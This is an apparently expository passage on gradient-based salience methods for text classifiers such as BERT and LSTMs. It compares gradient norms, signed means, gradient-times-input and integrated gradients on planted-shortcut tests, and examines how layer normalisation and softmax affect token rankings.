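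The signed mean is the hardest of the five to justify. Raising all 768 values of an embedding together has no particular meaning, because the axes along which a model stores its embeddings are largely an accident of training. An LSTM first multiplies each embedding by a matrix, so one could rotate all the embeddings and build the reverse rotation into that matrix without changing any prediction. If we rotate the example by 45 degrees, A's gradient changes from (3, −3) to (4.24, 0) and its signed mean from 0 to 2.12. B and C both get 0.71, so A moves from last place to first even though the model's predictions are the same.

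Rotation can change the L1 norm and the element-wise norm, but not the L2 norm or the dot product. After rotation, A's embedding is (0, 1.41) and both of its products are zero, so its element-wise norm falls from 4.24 to 0.

Before its first layer, BERT normalises each token's vector, partly by subtracting the mean of the vector's values. Adding the same amount to every value therefore has no effect on the prediction. As a result, the gradient with respect to the embeddings before this step has a signed mean of zero for every token, and ranking tokens by signed mean only sorts rounding errors. The signed mean can be nonzero if the gradient is taken with respect to the embeddings after normalisation.

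### Cancellation in 768 dimensions

Heavy cancellation like token A's is normal when a gradient has many values. Suppose that all 768 values of a gradient have the same size s and that their signs are random. The absolute values add up to 768s, but the signed values typically add up to only about 28s, positive or negative (the square root of 768 is 27.7). More than 96% of the total therefore cancels, and the sign of the remainder is random.

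A token with a very large gradient would then get a large signed mean with an unpredictable sign, so it would land at either the top or the bottom of the ranking. If a planted token came first in half of the texts and last in the other half, the signed mean's precision would be 0.5. The results for planted shortcuts fit this pattern. On BERT, the signed mean had a precision between 0.34 and 0.46, far below that of the gradient norm but far above that of random scores, which was at most 0.01 on the long IMDB reviews.

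The mean ranks also fit this explanation. Two planted tokens would both be at the top in only a quarter of the texts, and in the rest one would have to read almost to the end of the ranking to find both. The mean rank for two tokens should therefore be about one and a half times that for one. On Toxicity, with gradients of the logit, the mean rank was 48 for the single token and 70 and 72 for the two-token shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues do not offer this explanation, and they report two cases where the signed mean had a higher precision than both norms, both with LSTMs on Toxicity. The signed mean had a precision of 0.59 for the single token and 0.60 for the ordered pair, where L1 had 0.55 and L2 had 0.56.

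Cancellation is easier to defend in the dot product. If A's embedding grows from (1, 1) to (2, 2), one value raises the output by 3 and the other lowers it by 3. Zero is therefore correct as a measure of A's contribution, as far as the linear approximation holds, but it doesn't show that the output is very sensitive to changes in A's embedding in other directions.

### What the norms give up

A norm doesn't show whether a token supports or opposes the predicted label. In a review containing "superb" and "dull", both words may get high scores even if only one supports the label. In a two-class model with a single logit, the gradient norm is the same for both classes, since switching classes only reverses the gradient's sign.

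How much this matters depends on the task. Someone looking for an unknown shortcut can check the training data to see which label a highly ranked token goes with. But someone who wants to know why a model rejected a particular application needs to separate the evidence for rejection from the evidence against it.

The order of operations also matters when using norms. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) tests how well salience methods explain why a language model prefers one next word to another. It generally takes an input token's score for one word and subtracts the token's score for the other. For the L1 and L2 norms, however, it subtracts the gradients before taking the norm. Suppose a token's gradient is (1, 1) for one word and (−1, −1) for the other. The two norms are equal, so subtracting them gives 0, as if the token did not affect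 the choice. Subtracting the gradients first gives (2, 2), which has an L2 norm of 2.83. The dot product gives the same result in either order.

The element-wise norm also favours tokens with long embeddings. If a token's embedding doubles and its gradient stays the same, its score doubles. One possible defence is that length carries information. *NormXLogit* (2024) proposes multiplying another importance score by the L2 norm of the token's input embedding, and reports that including the norm can make the scores more faithful. But its evidence comes from altering or removing high-scoring tokens, and embedding length on its own also did well when Zaman and Belinkov removed the top words. So a good result in such a test is not enough to show that the norm reflects the particular prediction.

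### Two meanings of "mean"

Papers use "mean" for two rules that behave very differently. The first averages the absolute values of the gradient's components, which gives the L1 norm divided by the number of components, d. Since d is the same for every token, this rule ranks tokens exactly as the L1 norm does. The second averages the components with their signs, so positive and negative values cancel.

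Software makes it easy to confuse a mean gradient with an L1 norm. Captum's Saliency class returns absolute gradients by default, and a user who wants signed ones must set the "abs" option to False. In the Captum source code, the class takes the absolute value of each entry and returns an array of the same size as the input, without aggregating over the embedding. A user who then averages over the embedding may think the result is a mean gradient, but it is a rescaled L1 norm.

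Zaman and Belinkov used Captum for their experiments, and their formula for Saliency includes the absolute value. They point out that this is why Saliency was the only method for which the mean did as well as the L2 norm. They also tested *guided backpropagation*, a variant of the gradient that lets only positive values pass backwards through ReLUs, which are network units that turn negative numbers into zero. According to Captum's *algorithms comparison matrix*, the method makes sense for models that contain ReLUs. The translation test used two types of model, BERT and XLM-R, whose layers use a smoother function instead, so guided backpropagation should return the ordinary gradient with its signs. With the L2 norm, it scored 0.5664, the same as Saliency to four decimals. With the mean, it scored 0.0026, compared with 0.5676 for Saliency, whose absolute values cannot cancel.

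For gradient-times-input, "mean" usually refers to the signed mean of the products g_j x_j. This is the dot product divided by d, so it ranks tokens as the dot product does.

The word "saliency" also has more than one meaning. *GlobEnc* (2022), a paper on salience in transformer models such as BERT, uses it for the element-wise norm. Xplique, another software library, uses it for a score on images, the largest absolute value among a pixel's three colour channels.

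| Name | What it computes | Same ranking as |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency with mean, Captum's default | Mean of absolute gradient values | L1 norm |
| Gradient with mean, Bastings and colleagues | Mean of signed gradient values | Signed mean |
| Input times gradient with mean | Mean of signed products | Dot product |
| Saliency, *GlobEnc* | L2 norm of the products | Element-wise norm |
| Saliency for images, Xplique | Largest absolute gradient value | None of the five |

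This confusion may have distorted the results of at least one experiment. In a 2021 study of shortcuts, Pouya Pezeshkpour and colleagues used the mean, citing Atanasova and colleagues, and found only 12–13% of the single-token shortcuts in SST2. Bastings and colleagues attribute this low figure to the signed mean. In Atanasova and colleagues' study, the mean of the plain gradient had done about as well as the L2 norm, which suggests that it was a mean of absolute values. Still, the signed mean had a precision of at least 0.41 on the same type of shortcut in Bastings and colleagues' experiments, so it probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

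### How much the rule changes the results

Atanasova and colleagues compared the mean and the L2 norm on three datasets and three types of network. Their overall score averages five properties, each scaled between 0 and 1: agreement with human highlights, the masking curve, how well the scores predict the model's confidence, whether similar models receive similar explanations, and whether similar texts do. The table shows their results for BERT on e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with human highlights, alongside those of Zaman and Belinkov.

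| Test | Products, signed mean | Products, L2 norm | Gradient, absolute mean | Gradient, L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atanasova: five properties | 0.364 | 0.796 | 0.772 | 0.781 |
| Atanasova: masking curve (lower is better) | 56.98 | 37.05 | 37.98 | 38.01 |
| Atanasova: human highlights | 0.356 | 0.624 | 0.614 | 0.615 |
| Zaman: translations | 0.0588 | 0.7202 | 0.5676 | 0.5664 |
| Zaman: removing the top words | 0.2945 | 0.3146 | 0.3075 | 0.3158 |
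| Zaman: human highlights | 0.395 | 0.651 | 0.653 | 0.653 |

Random scores got 56.05 in the masking test, so the signed mean of the products was no better than chance at finding the words the model's output depended on. Signed averaging also hurt integrated gradients, though less. In the translation test, integrated gradients scored 0.1878 with the mean and 0.6095 with the L2 norm.

The mean does badly because positive and negative products can cancel when they are averaged. Atanasova and colleagues suspect instead that averaging so many values smooths out their differences. But the mean of the gradient's absolute values, which cannot cancel, averages just as many values and scored 0.772 in their results, almost the same as the L2 norm.

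The L2 norm of the products had a higher overall score than their mean in all nine combinations of dataset and network, though the gap was sometimes small, as with the convolutional network on tweets (0.636 against 0.613). The L2 norm did not always rank tokens well, however. On film reviews with BERT, it improved the masking result from 64.47 to 50.22 (lower is better), but random scores did slightly better, at 49.26.

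Signs were useful for one of the five properties. The signed mean of the products predicted the convolutional network's confidence better than the L2 norm did. This makes sense because confidence depends on the balance of evidence for and against a class, and a norm counts both as positive.

The large gap in the translation test is hard to interpret because replacing a signed mean with an L2 norm makes two changes at once. It stops values from cancelling within a token, and it moves tokens with strong negative scores from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Three other methods in that test, including LIME, produce a single signed score per word, so nothing can cancel within the embedding, yet they also did badly, scoring between 0.04 and 0.23. The test may therefore favour unsigned scores in general.

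Neither study included the absolute value of the dot product, which would separate the two effects because it ignores the direction of influence but still allows cancellation. In the example with three tokens, it gives scores of 0, 2 and 4 and so ranks the tokens C, B, A, an order that none of the five rules produces.

The gap between the mean and the L2 norm also nearly disappears when one removes the top words and measures the loss of confidence. It reverses, to 0.3072 for the mean and 0.2980 for the L2 norm, when one explains the model's loss, a measure of its error, instead of its top prediction score. Bastings and colleagues did not test the element-wise norm, so its success in the other two studies does not show how well it would find planted shortcuts.

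### From tokens to words and from texts to datasets

A norm can also replace the sum in integrated gradients. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) use the L2 norm for both the gradient and integrated gradients, and take absolute values of LIME's weights. This makes all scores non-negative and easy to compare with human highlights, which only mark words as important or not, but integrated gradients loses its completeness.

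Chiang and Lee then aggregate the scores again, because people highlight whole words while the scores are for BERT's word pieces. They give each word the highest score among its pieces. Zaman and Belinkov add up scores when several words in a translation match one English word. The choice can change a ranking, because adding favours words that the tokenizer splits into many pieces. If the three pieces of "unwatchable" score 2 each and "dull" scores 3, the maximum puts "dull" first, while the sum gives "unwatchable" 6 and puts it first.

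Researchers also use signed and absolute means to summarise a word's role across a whole dataset. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of a classifier that detects dementia from text, computes both over all occurrences of a word. A word that scores 0.4 in one text and −0.4 in another has a mean signed score of 0 and a mean absolute score of 0.4. The signed mean indicates whether the word tends to support a prediction of dementia, and the absolute mean indicates how strongly it affects the prediction in either direction. The signs have a clear meaning here because each score refers to a whole token rather than to one of the 768 values in its embedding.

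## Why the gradient norm wins on BERT and loses on recurrent networks

Before Bastings and colleagues tried the gradient norm on BERT, there was good evidence against using it on text. Poerner and colleagues compared it with gradient-times-input on their hybrid documents, where a method gets a hit if its top word comes from a document of the predicted class. On Yelp reviews with a GRU (gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM), gradient-times-input got a hit 88% of the time. The gradient's L2 norm got a hit 61% of the time, less often than picking a word at random (69%).

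| Network | Yelp: L2 norm | Yelp: gradient-times-input | Yelp: random | Newsgroups: L2 norm | Newsgroups: gradient-times-input | Newsgroups: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| LSTM | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| CNN | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.21 |

Poerner and colleagues attribute the poor results to the norm's lack of a sign. A hybrid Yelp document usually mixes praise and complaints, so a method that found the most influential word but ignored the direction of its influence would get about as many hits as a random choice. The norm performed at roughly that level on the CNN, a convolutional network that looks for short patterns of words.

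But the missing sign can't explain the newsgroup results, because the norm lacks a sign on both networks, yet it scored 0.79 on the CNN and only 0.25 on the LSTM. It seems to have a further weakness on recurrent networks. Poerner and colleagues had suspected saturation, because the LSTM's internal functions flatten out at large values. The usual remedy, averaging the gradients along a path from zero, hardly helped. It raised the norm's score from 0.25 to 0.26 and that of gradient-times-input from 0.59 to 0.60. They note that the path may need smaller steps.

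### Nine tests with planted shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues found that the gradient norm did similarly poorly on their LSTM but did well on BERT. The table gives the precision for each test, with the mean rank in brackets. The LSTM column shows results for the L2 norm. On BERT, the L1 and L2 norms did equally well.

| Test | BERT: norm | BERT: gradient-times-input | LSTM: norm | LSTM: gradient-times-input |
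|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, single token | 0.99 (1) | 0.29 (17) | 0.95 (1) | 1.00 (1) |
| SST2, token in context | 0.99 (2) | 0.58 (17) | 0.50 (11) | 0.76 (8) |
| SST2, ordered pair | 1.00 (2) | 0.31 (24) | 0.51 (15) | 0.92 (3) |
| IMDB, single token | 0.99 (1) | 0.59 (106) | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.87 (2) | 0.35 (214) | 0.50 (22) | 0.35 (212) |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.96 (2) | 0.50 (189) | 0.52 (50) | 0.81 (24) |
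| Toxicity, single token | 0.99 (1) | 0.41 (33) | 0.37 (2) | 1.00 (1) |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.99 (2) | 0.43 (88) | 0.54 (26) | 0.68 (16) |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 1.00 (2) | 0.47 (69) | 0.56 (13) | 0.88 (5) |

On BERT, the gradient norm had a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of the nine tests, while gradient-times-input never exceeded 0.59. The norm led by at least 0.40 in every test. Its lowest precision was 0.87, for the token in context on the long IMDB reviews. Its mean rank there still rounded to 2, the best possible value for two tokens, so a planted token that missed the top two was usually just below them.

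On the LSTM, gradient-times-input did better than the gradient norm in seven tests, tied in one and did worse in one. The norm still nearly always found the single token in both sets of film reviews, and in Toxicity that token had a mean rank of 2. On the two-token shortcuts, the norm's precision is close to 0.5, which suggests that it usually finds one token and misses the other. The norm measures only the gradient's size, so the missed token must have a fairly small gradient. Gradient-times-input uses the same gradient but usually finds both tokens, so the extra information must come from the embedding, either from its length or from its angle to the gradient.

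On the LSTM, gradient-times-input did worse than the gradient norm on only one test, the token in context on IMDB. Its mean rank was 212 in reviews of about 239 tokens, so a developer would have to read nearly the whole ranking to find both tokens. The mean rank with the norm was 22.

An unsigned score is also better suited to planted shortcuts than to Yelp documents. The shortcut determines the label, so the text rarely contains equally strong evidence for the other label, and ignoring the sign does little harm. In the abstract of the December 2022 conference version, Bastings and colleagues describe the norm as a method "judged to be too simplistic" that works remarkably well for BERT. They recommend the L2 norm only to people who use BERT and want to know whether a simple combination of tokens could determine the label.

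### The dispute over "dragon" and "lizard"

Bastings and colleagues also used their results to explain an earlier failure. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) planted a shortcut in 30% of the SST2 training reviews, adding the word "dragon" to positive reviews and "lizard" to negative ones, and then trained BERT on the data. The planted word got the highest score only 12.1% of the time with the gradient and 13.5% with integrated gradients. Picking one of about 20 tokens at random would find it about 5% of the time.

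Pezeshkpour and colleagues preferred the mean to the L2 norm because the mean gives a sense of which tokens count for a prediction and which count against it. They cited a study by Atanasova and colleagues, but it offers weak support for this choice. According to the version reprinted in the thesis *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), averaging sometimes lowered agreement with human highlights to the level of an untrained model.

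Bastings and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the mean, but the experiment's design may also have contributed. Pezeshkpour and colleagues added "dragon" only to positive reviews, so BERT could predict the label correctly without it. If the model relied on "superb" more than on "dragon" in some review, a faithful method would rank "superb" first and fail the test. Bastings and colleagues avoided this problem by having the shortcut determine the label, regardless of the review's original label.

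It is also unclear whether the criticism of the mean applies to integrated gradients. Averaging the products of gradient and embedding gives the same ranking as summing them, so if Pezeshkpour and colleagues averaged these products, the 13.5% needs another explanation.

A March 2022 revision of their paper leaves this experiment out of the main text. It keeps a test from the July 2021 version on 100 IMDB reviews that contain a rating such as 8/10. To check that BERT used the ratings, the researchers changed them to 1 in positive reviews and to 10 in negative ones, which flipped 38% of the predictions. The five highest-scored tokens included a number from 1 to 10 in 64% of the reviews when the gradient was used to score them, and in 78% when integrated gradients was used.

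These figures are far better than 12%, but the test is easier because any number in the top five counts. Many ratings contain two numbers, which helps a method with unreliable signs. If the "8" and the "10" each land at the top or the bottom of the ranking by chance, then 75% of the time at least one of them is at the top. So we can't conclude from the 64% that the mean is a good choice, or judge from the 12% how bad it is.

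### Residual connections

Bastings and colleagues suggest one reason why the norm does better on BERT than on the LSTM. BERT has *residual connections*, which add the input of a block of the network to its output. If a block computes F(h) from a vector h, the next block receives

$$h' = h + F(h)$$

During backpropagation, the gradient with respect to the block's input h is the gradient with respect to its output h' plus a term that depends on F. Part of the gradient therefore bypasses the block, which should make the gradient less noisy by the time it reaches the embeddings.

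They did not test this hypothesis, for example by comparing networks with and without residual connections. Their LSTM also isn't obviously prone to noisy gradients. It has only one layer in each direction, followed by an attention layer that gives the classifier a weighted combination of all positions, so the gradient doesn't pass through a deep stack. Poerner and colleagues also point out that gated recurrent networks have their own additive path through the memory.

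A cleaner gradient would help both methods, since gradient-times-input uses the same gradient as the norm. But gradient-times-input did worse on BERT than on the LSTM in eight of the nine tests and no better in the other. Residual connections may help explain why the norm works on BERT, but something else must make the dot product do worse there.

### Large scores with the wrong sign

On SST2, gradient-times-input ranked BERT's single planted token first in 29% of the reviews, far more often than chance. Yet the token's mean rank was 17, in reviews of little more than 20 tokens, which is worse than a random ranking would give, so the token must often have ranked close to last. This pattern, which Bastings and colleagues do not discuss, suggests that the token's score usually has the largest magnitude but often the wrong sign, as if the token counted against the label it determines.

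One can check this inference with some arithmetic. Suppose the planted token comes first with probability P, the precision, and last in all other texts. In texts of n tokens, its mean rank would be

$$P + (1-P)\,n$$

If it instead landed anywhere below first place at random, the mean rank would be about half as large:

$$P + (1-P)\,\frac{n+2}{2}$$

The mean ranks of the random scores on the LSTM imply that the test texts average about 21, 239 and 53 tokens, though the paper doesn't give the exact lengths.

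| Single token, BERT | Precision | Expected mean rank if otherwise last | Expected mean rank if otherwise random | Observed mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.29 | 15 | 8 | 17 |
| IMDB | 0.59 | 99 | 50 | 106 |
| Toxicity | 0.41 | 32 | 17 | 33 |

The observed ranks are close to the values for a token that is either first or last. They are slightly higher, as expected, because BERT's tokenizer splits rare words into pieces, which makes the texts longer.

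But the good fit for Toxicity is probably a coincidence. The token in context had a mean rank of 88 on that dataset, which is impossible in texts that average 53 tokens, so BERT's version of the comments must average at least 88 tokens. At that length, the single token's expected mean rank is 52 if it ranks last whenever the method misses it, and 27 if its rank in those cases is random. The observed 33 is closer to 27. Comments vary a lot in length, so the misses may have been mostly in short ones. Still, the wrong sign explains the film reviews much better than it explains Toxicity.

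The ordered pair on SST2 fits the explanation well. Its mean rank was 24, about the length of a review in BERT's tokens, so at least one of the two planted tokens was at or near the bottom in almost every review. A low score may be correct here. In "a #1 slow but tender #0 film", #1 comes first and the label is 1, but the model may treat #0 as weak evidence for label 0. A method that measures contribution should then give #0 a negative score, while precision at k requires both tokens at the top. This gives the norm, which is never negative, an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

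But the single token has no such excuse. It alone determines the label, so a negative score for it is simply wrong.

### Layer normalisation ignores scale

BERT's design gives a reason why the sign could be unreliable. For each token, it adds three vectors: the word embedding t_i, a position embedding p_i that depends on where the token stands, and a segment embedding s_i that tells the first text from the second in tasks with two texts. Call the sum e_i. Before the first layer, BERT applies *layer normalisation* to it:

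$$\text{LN}(e) = \gamma \odot \frac{e - \mu(e)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(e) + \varepsilon}} + \beta$$

Here μ(e) and σ²(e) are the mean and variance of the vector's 768 values, γ and β are learned vectors, ⊙ multiplies value by value, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

If e_i doubles, its mean and its standard deviation double too, and the factor of two cancels. Apart from the tiny effect of ε, multiplying e_i by any positive number c leaves the normalised vector unchanged. The rest of the network receives only that normalised vector, so the output f stays the same as well:

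$$f(\dots, c\,e_i, \dots) = f(\dots, e_i, \dots)$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on c. Taking the derivative with respect to c at c = 1 therefore gives

$$e_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i} f = 0$$

The gradient is always perpendicular to the summed embedding. Gradient-times-input on that sum is therefore zero for every token, however important, so any ranking comes from ε and rounding errors.

Using the word embedding alone doesn't solve the problem. Its gradient g_i is the same as that of the sum, because t_i enters the model only through the sum. The dot product can now differ from zero, but it must satisfy

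$$g_i \cdot t_i = -\,g_i \cdot (p_i + s_i)$$

So the word's score is exactly the negative of the score for its position and segment.

An example with two values per vector shows how this affects the sign. A simplified model divides the summed vector by its length, without subtracting the mean, and outputs the first value. For e = (3, 4), which has length 5, the output is 0.6 and the gradient is (0.128, −0.096). The dot product of e and the gradient is 0.384 − 0.384 = 0. We can split e into a word part and a position part in two different ways.

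| Word embedding | Position embedding | Sum | Word's gradient-times-input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | (2, 0) | (3, 4) | −0.256 |
| (3, 1) | (0, 3) | (3, 4) | 0.288 |

The model receives the same vector in both cases and makes the same prediction for the same reasons. The word's score is negative in one case and positive in the other only because the sum splits differently. The gradient norm is 0.16 in both cases.

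This fits the pattern in the film reviews. A token with a very large gradient tends to get a large dot product, but its sign depends on the gradient's direction relative to the position and segment embeddings. The LSTM of Bastings and colleagues feeds its word embeddings directly into the recurrent layer, where their scale matters, so nothing forces the dot product to zero.

Bastings and colleagues don't give enough detail to tell whether this is the actual cause. They describe x_i only as the token's embedding, which could mean the word embedding, the sum, or the vector after normalisation. If it is the vector after normalisation, the first normalisation no longer forces the score to zero. But another of their results suggests that scale is irrelevant. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline, which shrinks the embeddings towards zero, had the same precision on BERT as gradient-times-input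 in all nine tests.

### Repairing the dot product

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, analysed the same problem from a different direction. They wanted scores that add up to the model's output, and checked layer by layer whether gradient-times-input preserves the total. For layer normalisation they proved that the scores of the inputs, R(x_i), and those of the outputs, R(y_i), satisfy

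$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon + \sigma^2}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

If the variance σ² is 1 and ε is 0.001, only about a thousandth of the total survives. (The paper describes the normalisation as running across the tokens of a text, whereas BERT normalises the values within each token's vector. The algebra is the same, but in BERT's case the total vanishes for each token separately.)

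To fix this, they treat the denominator in the normalisation as a constant when computing the gradient. The prediction doesn't change, but the normalisation now behaves like a linear function, so a larger embedding counts as a larger contribution. In PyTorch, this takes one extra call to `detach` in each normalisation layer. They also treat the attention weights as constants in the attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that mix information between tokens.

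Ali and colleagues tested the rankings by starting with a text of only unknown-word tokens and restoring the original tokens one by one, highest score first. They measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, so a larger area means a better ranking.

| Ranking | SST2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.664 | 0.673 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.847 | 0.920 |
| With constant attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 |
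| With constant normalisation factor | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| With both | 0.908 | 0.939 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the change to layer normalisation, which supports the derivation. But ordinary gradient-times-input was far better than random, so it can't have been mostly noise in these models. The models may not be comparable to the BERT of Bastings and colleagues. Ali and colleagues took the tokenizer and embeddings from a trained BERT, and their SST2 classifier reached 81.3% accuracy, compared with 93.1% for the BERT of Bastings and colleagues. If the embeddings Ali and colleagues used had already passed through the first normalisation, the dot product would also have kept some of its meaning.

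Another of their experiments shows why a signed method that works on BERT would be useful. They applied the repaired version to a DistilBERT model (a smaller relative of BERT) trained on SST2 and looked at the scores of names. "Lee", "barry" and "coen" pushed predictions most strongly towards positive, while "saddam hussein", "castro" and "chan" pushed them towards negative. The developer in the "eastwood" example was looking for this kind of dependence. The gradient norm might have ranked all six names highly, but it couldn't have separated the positive names from the negative ones.

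It is unclear whether the repaired dot product would find shortcuts as well as the norm does. Bastings and colleagues did not test the repaired version, and Ali and colleagues did not include the norm in their comparison.

### Short embeddings have large gradients

Layer normalisation also affects the gradient norm. The output depends only on the direction of the summed embedding, and a step of fixed size changes that direction more when the embedding is short. In the example with e = (3, 4), the output is 0.6 and the gradient norm is 0.16. Doubling e to (6, 8) leaves the output at 0.6 but halves the gradient norm to 0.08. A token can therefore rank high by gradient norm partly because its embedding is short.

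The planted tokens were new to BERT, and new embeddings usually start out as small random values. If their embeddings were still shorter than those of ordinary words after training, the gradient norm would favour the planted tokens whether or not the model relied on them. BERT adds position and segment embeddings to each token embedding before the first normalisation, which would reduce the effect. Taking the gradient after that normalisation would remove it. Bastings and colleagues do not report the lengths of the embeddings.

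In the data for the two-token shortcuts, some ordinary reviews contain a single special token that has no bearing on the label. If the gradient norm ranked that token first in these reviews too, some of its near-perfect precision on BERT would probably come from the embeddings rather than from the shortcut.

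## Explaining the logit or the probability

A gradient method can explain either the logit or the probability. In tests with planted shortcuts, Bastings and colleagues report that the gradient norm and gradient-times-input each had the same precision for both outputs in all nine tests, on BERT and on the LSTM. The choice mattered a lot for integrated gradients. On BERT, with the mask token as the baseline, its precision for the single-token shortcut in SST2 was 0.71 for the logit and 0.48 for the probability.

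### One logit and a sigmoid

The models in these tests have a single logit f, and the probability of class 1 is p = σ(f). The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{x_i}\,p = \sigma'(f)\,\nabla_{x_i} f = p(1-p)\,\nabla_{x_i} f$$

The factor p(1 − p) is positive and depends only on the model's output for the whole text, so it is the same for every token. If p is 0.95, every gradient is multiplied by 0.0475. The norms and the dot product shrink by the same factor, so the order of the tokens cannot change.

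The factor does matter when comparing scores across texts. It is 0.25 for p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 for p = 0.999, so averaging a word's probability scores over a dataset gives the uncertain prediction about 250 times as much weight as the confident one. Very confident predictions can also be affected by rounding. In single precision, p rounds to exactly 1 once the logit exceeds about 17, and a program that computes the slope from this rounded value gives every token a score of zero.

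The signed mean of the gradient should also rank tokens the same way for both outputs, and on the LSTM it had the same precision for both. On BERT, however, its precision differed in six of the nine tests, by up to 0.04. Rounding errors would explain this. If one takes the gradient before BERT's first normalisation, the signed mean consists only of rounding errors, which change when all the values are rescaled. Gradient-times-input had the same precision for both outputs, so its scores were probably not rounding errors. This suggests that Bastings and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the word embedding alone, in which case the sign of the score depends on the position embedding.

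### Several classes and a softmax

With a softmax, the probability of class c depends on all the logits, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_{x_i}\,p_c = p_c\Big(\nabla_{x_i} f_c - \sum_k p_k\,\nabla_{x_i} f_k\Big)$$

The sum is the average of the logit gradients of all classes, weighted by the class probabilities. It differs from token to token, so the ranking can change. Suppose a model classifies a post as electronics, medicine or space, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each token's embedding is the single number 1, so its gradient equals its gradient-times-input score.

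| Token | Gradient of electronics logit | Medicine logit | Space logit | Weighted average | Gradient of electronics probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| voltage | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| article | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0 |
| patient | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.7 | −0.35 |

Explaining the electronics logit puts "article" first, even though the word raises all three logits equally and so doesn't affect the prediction. Explaining the probability puts "voltage" first. "Patient" gets a positive score for the logit because it raises the electronics logit, but a negative score for the probability because it raises the medicine logit much more.

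With two classes, the formula simplifies to

$$\nabla_{x_i}\,p_1 = p_1p_2\,(\nabla_{x_i} f_1 - \nabla_{x_i} f_2)$$

Explaining the probability therefore gives the same ranking as explaining the difference between the two logits. Explaining only one logit leaves out each token's effect on the other. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) proves the related result that, for linear classifiers trained by gradient descent, the difference between the two weight vectors of a softmax is equivalent to the single weight vector of a sigmoid.

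Poerner and colleagues compared explaining the logit with explaining the probability in 2018, although Bastings and colleagues later wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet measured the effect of this choice. The table shows how often the word that gradient-times-input ranked highest came from a document of the predicted class.

| Network | Yelp: logit | Yelp: probability | Newsgroups: logit | Newsgroups: probability |
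|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| LSTM | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| CNN | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

Poerner and colleagues also tested two hybrids of recurrent and convolutional networks. With all five networks, explaining the probability worked better on Yelp, while explaining the logit worked at least as well on the newsgroups. They suggest that a model with only two classes gains little by keeping the evidence for each class in its own logit. A word of praise could lower the negative logit instead of raising the positive one, and an explanation of the positive logit would miss it.

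Random starting weights could add to the problem. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) shows that the derivative of the usual training loss with respect to a logit is the class's probability minus its target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These derivatives sum to zero across the classes. With two classes, each training step moves the final layer's two weight vectors by equal amounts in opposite directions, so their sum keeps its random starting value unless something such as weight decay shrinks it. Both logits therefore contain the same randomly weighted part, which cancels out in the probability.

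However, explaining the probability does not always work better when there are two classes. In predicting whether a verb is singular or plural, gradient-times-input found the subject slightly more often when it explained the logit rather than the probability in three of four networks.

### How the sigmoid reweights the path

Integrated gradients can rank tokens differently for the two outputs even if the model has only one logit. Write z_k for the k-th point on the path from the baseline b to the input x. The score for the probability is then

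$$s_i = \left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sigma'\big(f(z_k)\big)\,\nabla_{x_i} f(z_k)\right]\cdot(x_i-b_i)$$

The slope σ′ is now inside the sum and varies from point to point. It is 0.25 where the logit is 0, but about 0.007 where the logit is 5 or −5. Tokens that affect the logit while it is near zero therefore get most of the credit.

Consider a model with two tokens of one value each:

$$f = 8\min(x_1,\,0.5) + 12\max(x_2-0.5,\,0)$$

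The path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Only x₁ affects the logit on the first half, raising it from 0 to 4, and only x₂ affects it on the second half, raising it from 4 to 10. Integrated gradients for the logit gives x₁ a score of 4 and x₂ a score of 6, so x₂ ranks first. The probability rises from 0.5 to 0.982 on the first half and only to 0.99995 on the second, so the scores for the probability are 0.48 for x₁ and 0.02 for x₂, and x₁ ranks first.

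A different starting value can reverse the ranking by probability. If we subtract 7 from f, the logit rises from −7 to −3 and then to 3. The logit scores are still 4 and 6, but the probability scores become 0.05 and 0.91, so x₂ now ranks first by both logit and probability.

Switching between the logit and the probability cannot change the ranking if the tokens' gradients keep the same proportions along the path, as they do in a linear model. The slope of the function that converts logits to probabilities then changes every token's score by the same factor. On BERT with a zero baseline, logits and probabilities had the same precision in all nine tests. Integrated gradients also matched gradient-times-input in these tests, which is expected if the gradients kept roughly the same proportions.

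With the mask token as the baseline, explaining the logit gave higher precision than explaining the probability in every test. The table gives the results for 1,000 steps, with the mean rank in brackets.

| Test, BERT with mask baseline | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| SST2, single token | 0.71 (2) | 0.48 (5) |
| SST2, token in context | 0.58 (14) | 0.48 (13) |
| SST2, ordered pair | 0.71 (5) | 0.56 (9) |
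| IMDB, single token | 0.99 (1) | 0.80 (10) |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.64 (109) | 0.47 (106) |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.61 (83) | 0.48 (95) |
| Toxicity, single token | 0.70 (4) | 0.28 (31) |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.50 (65) | 0.29 (66) |
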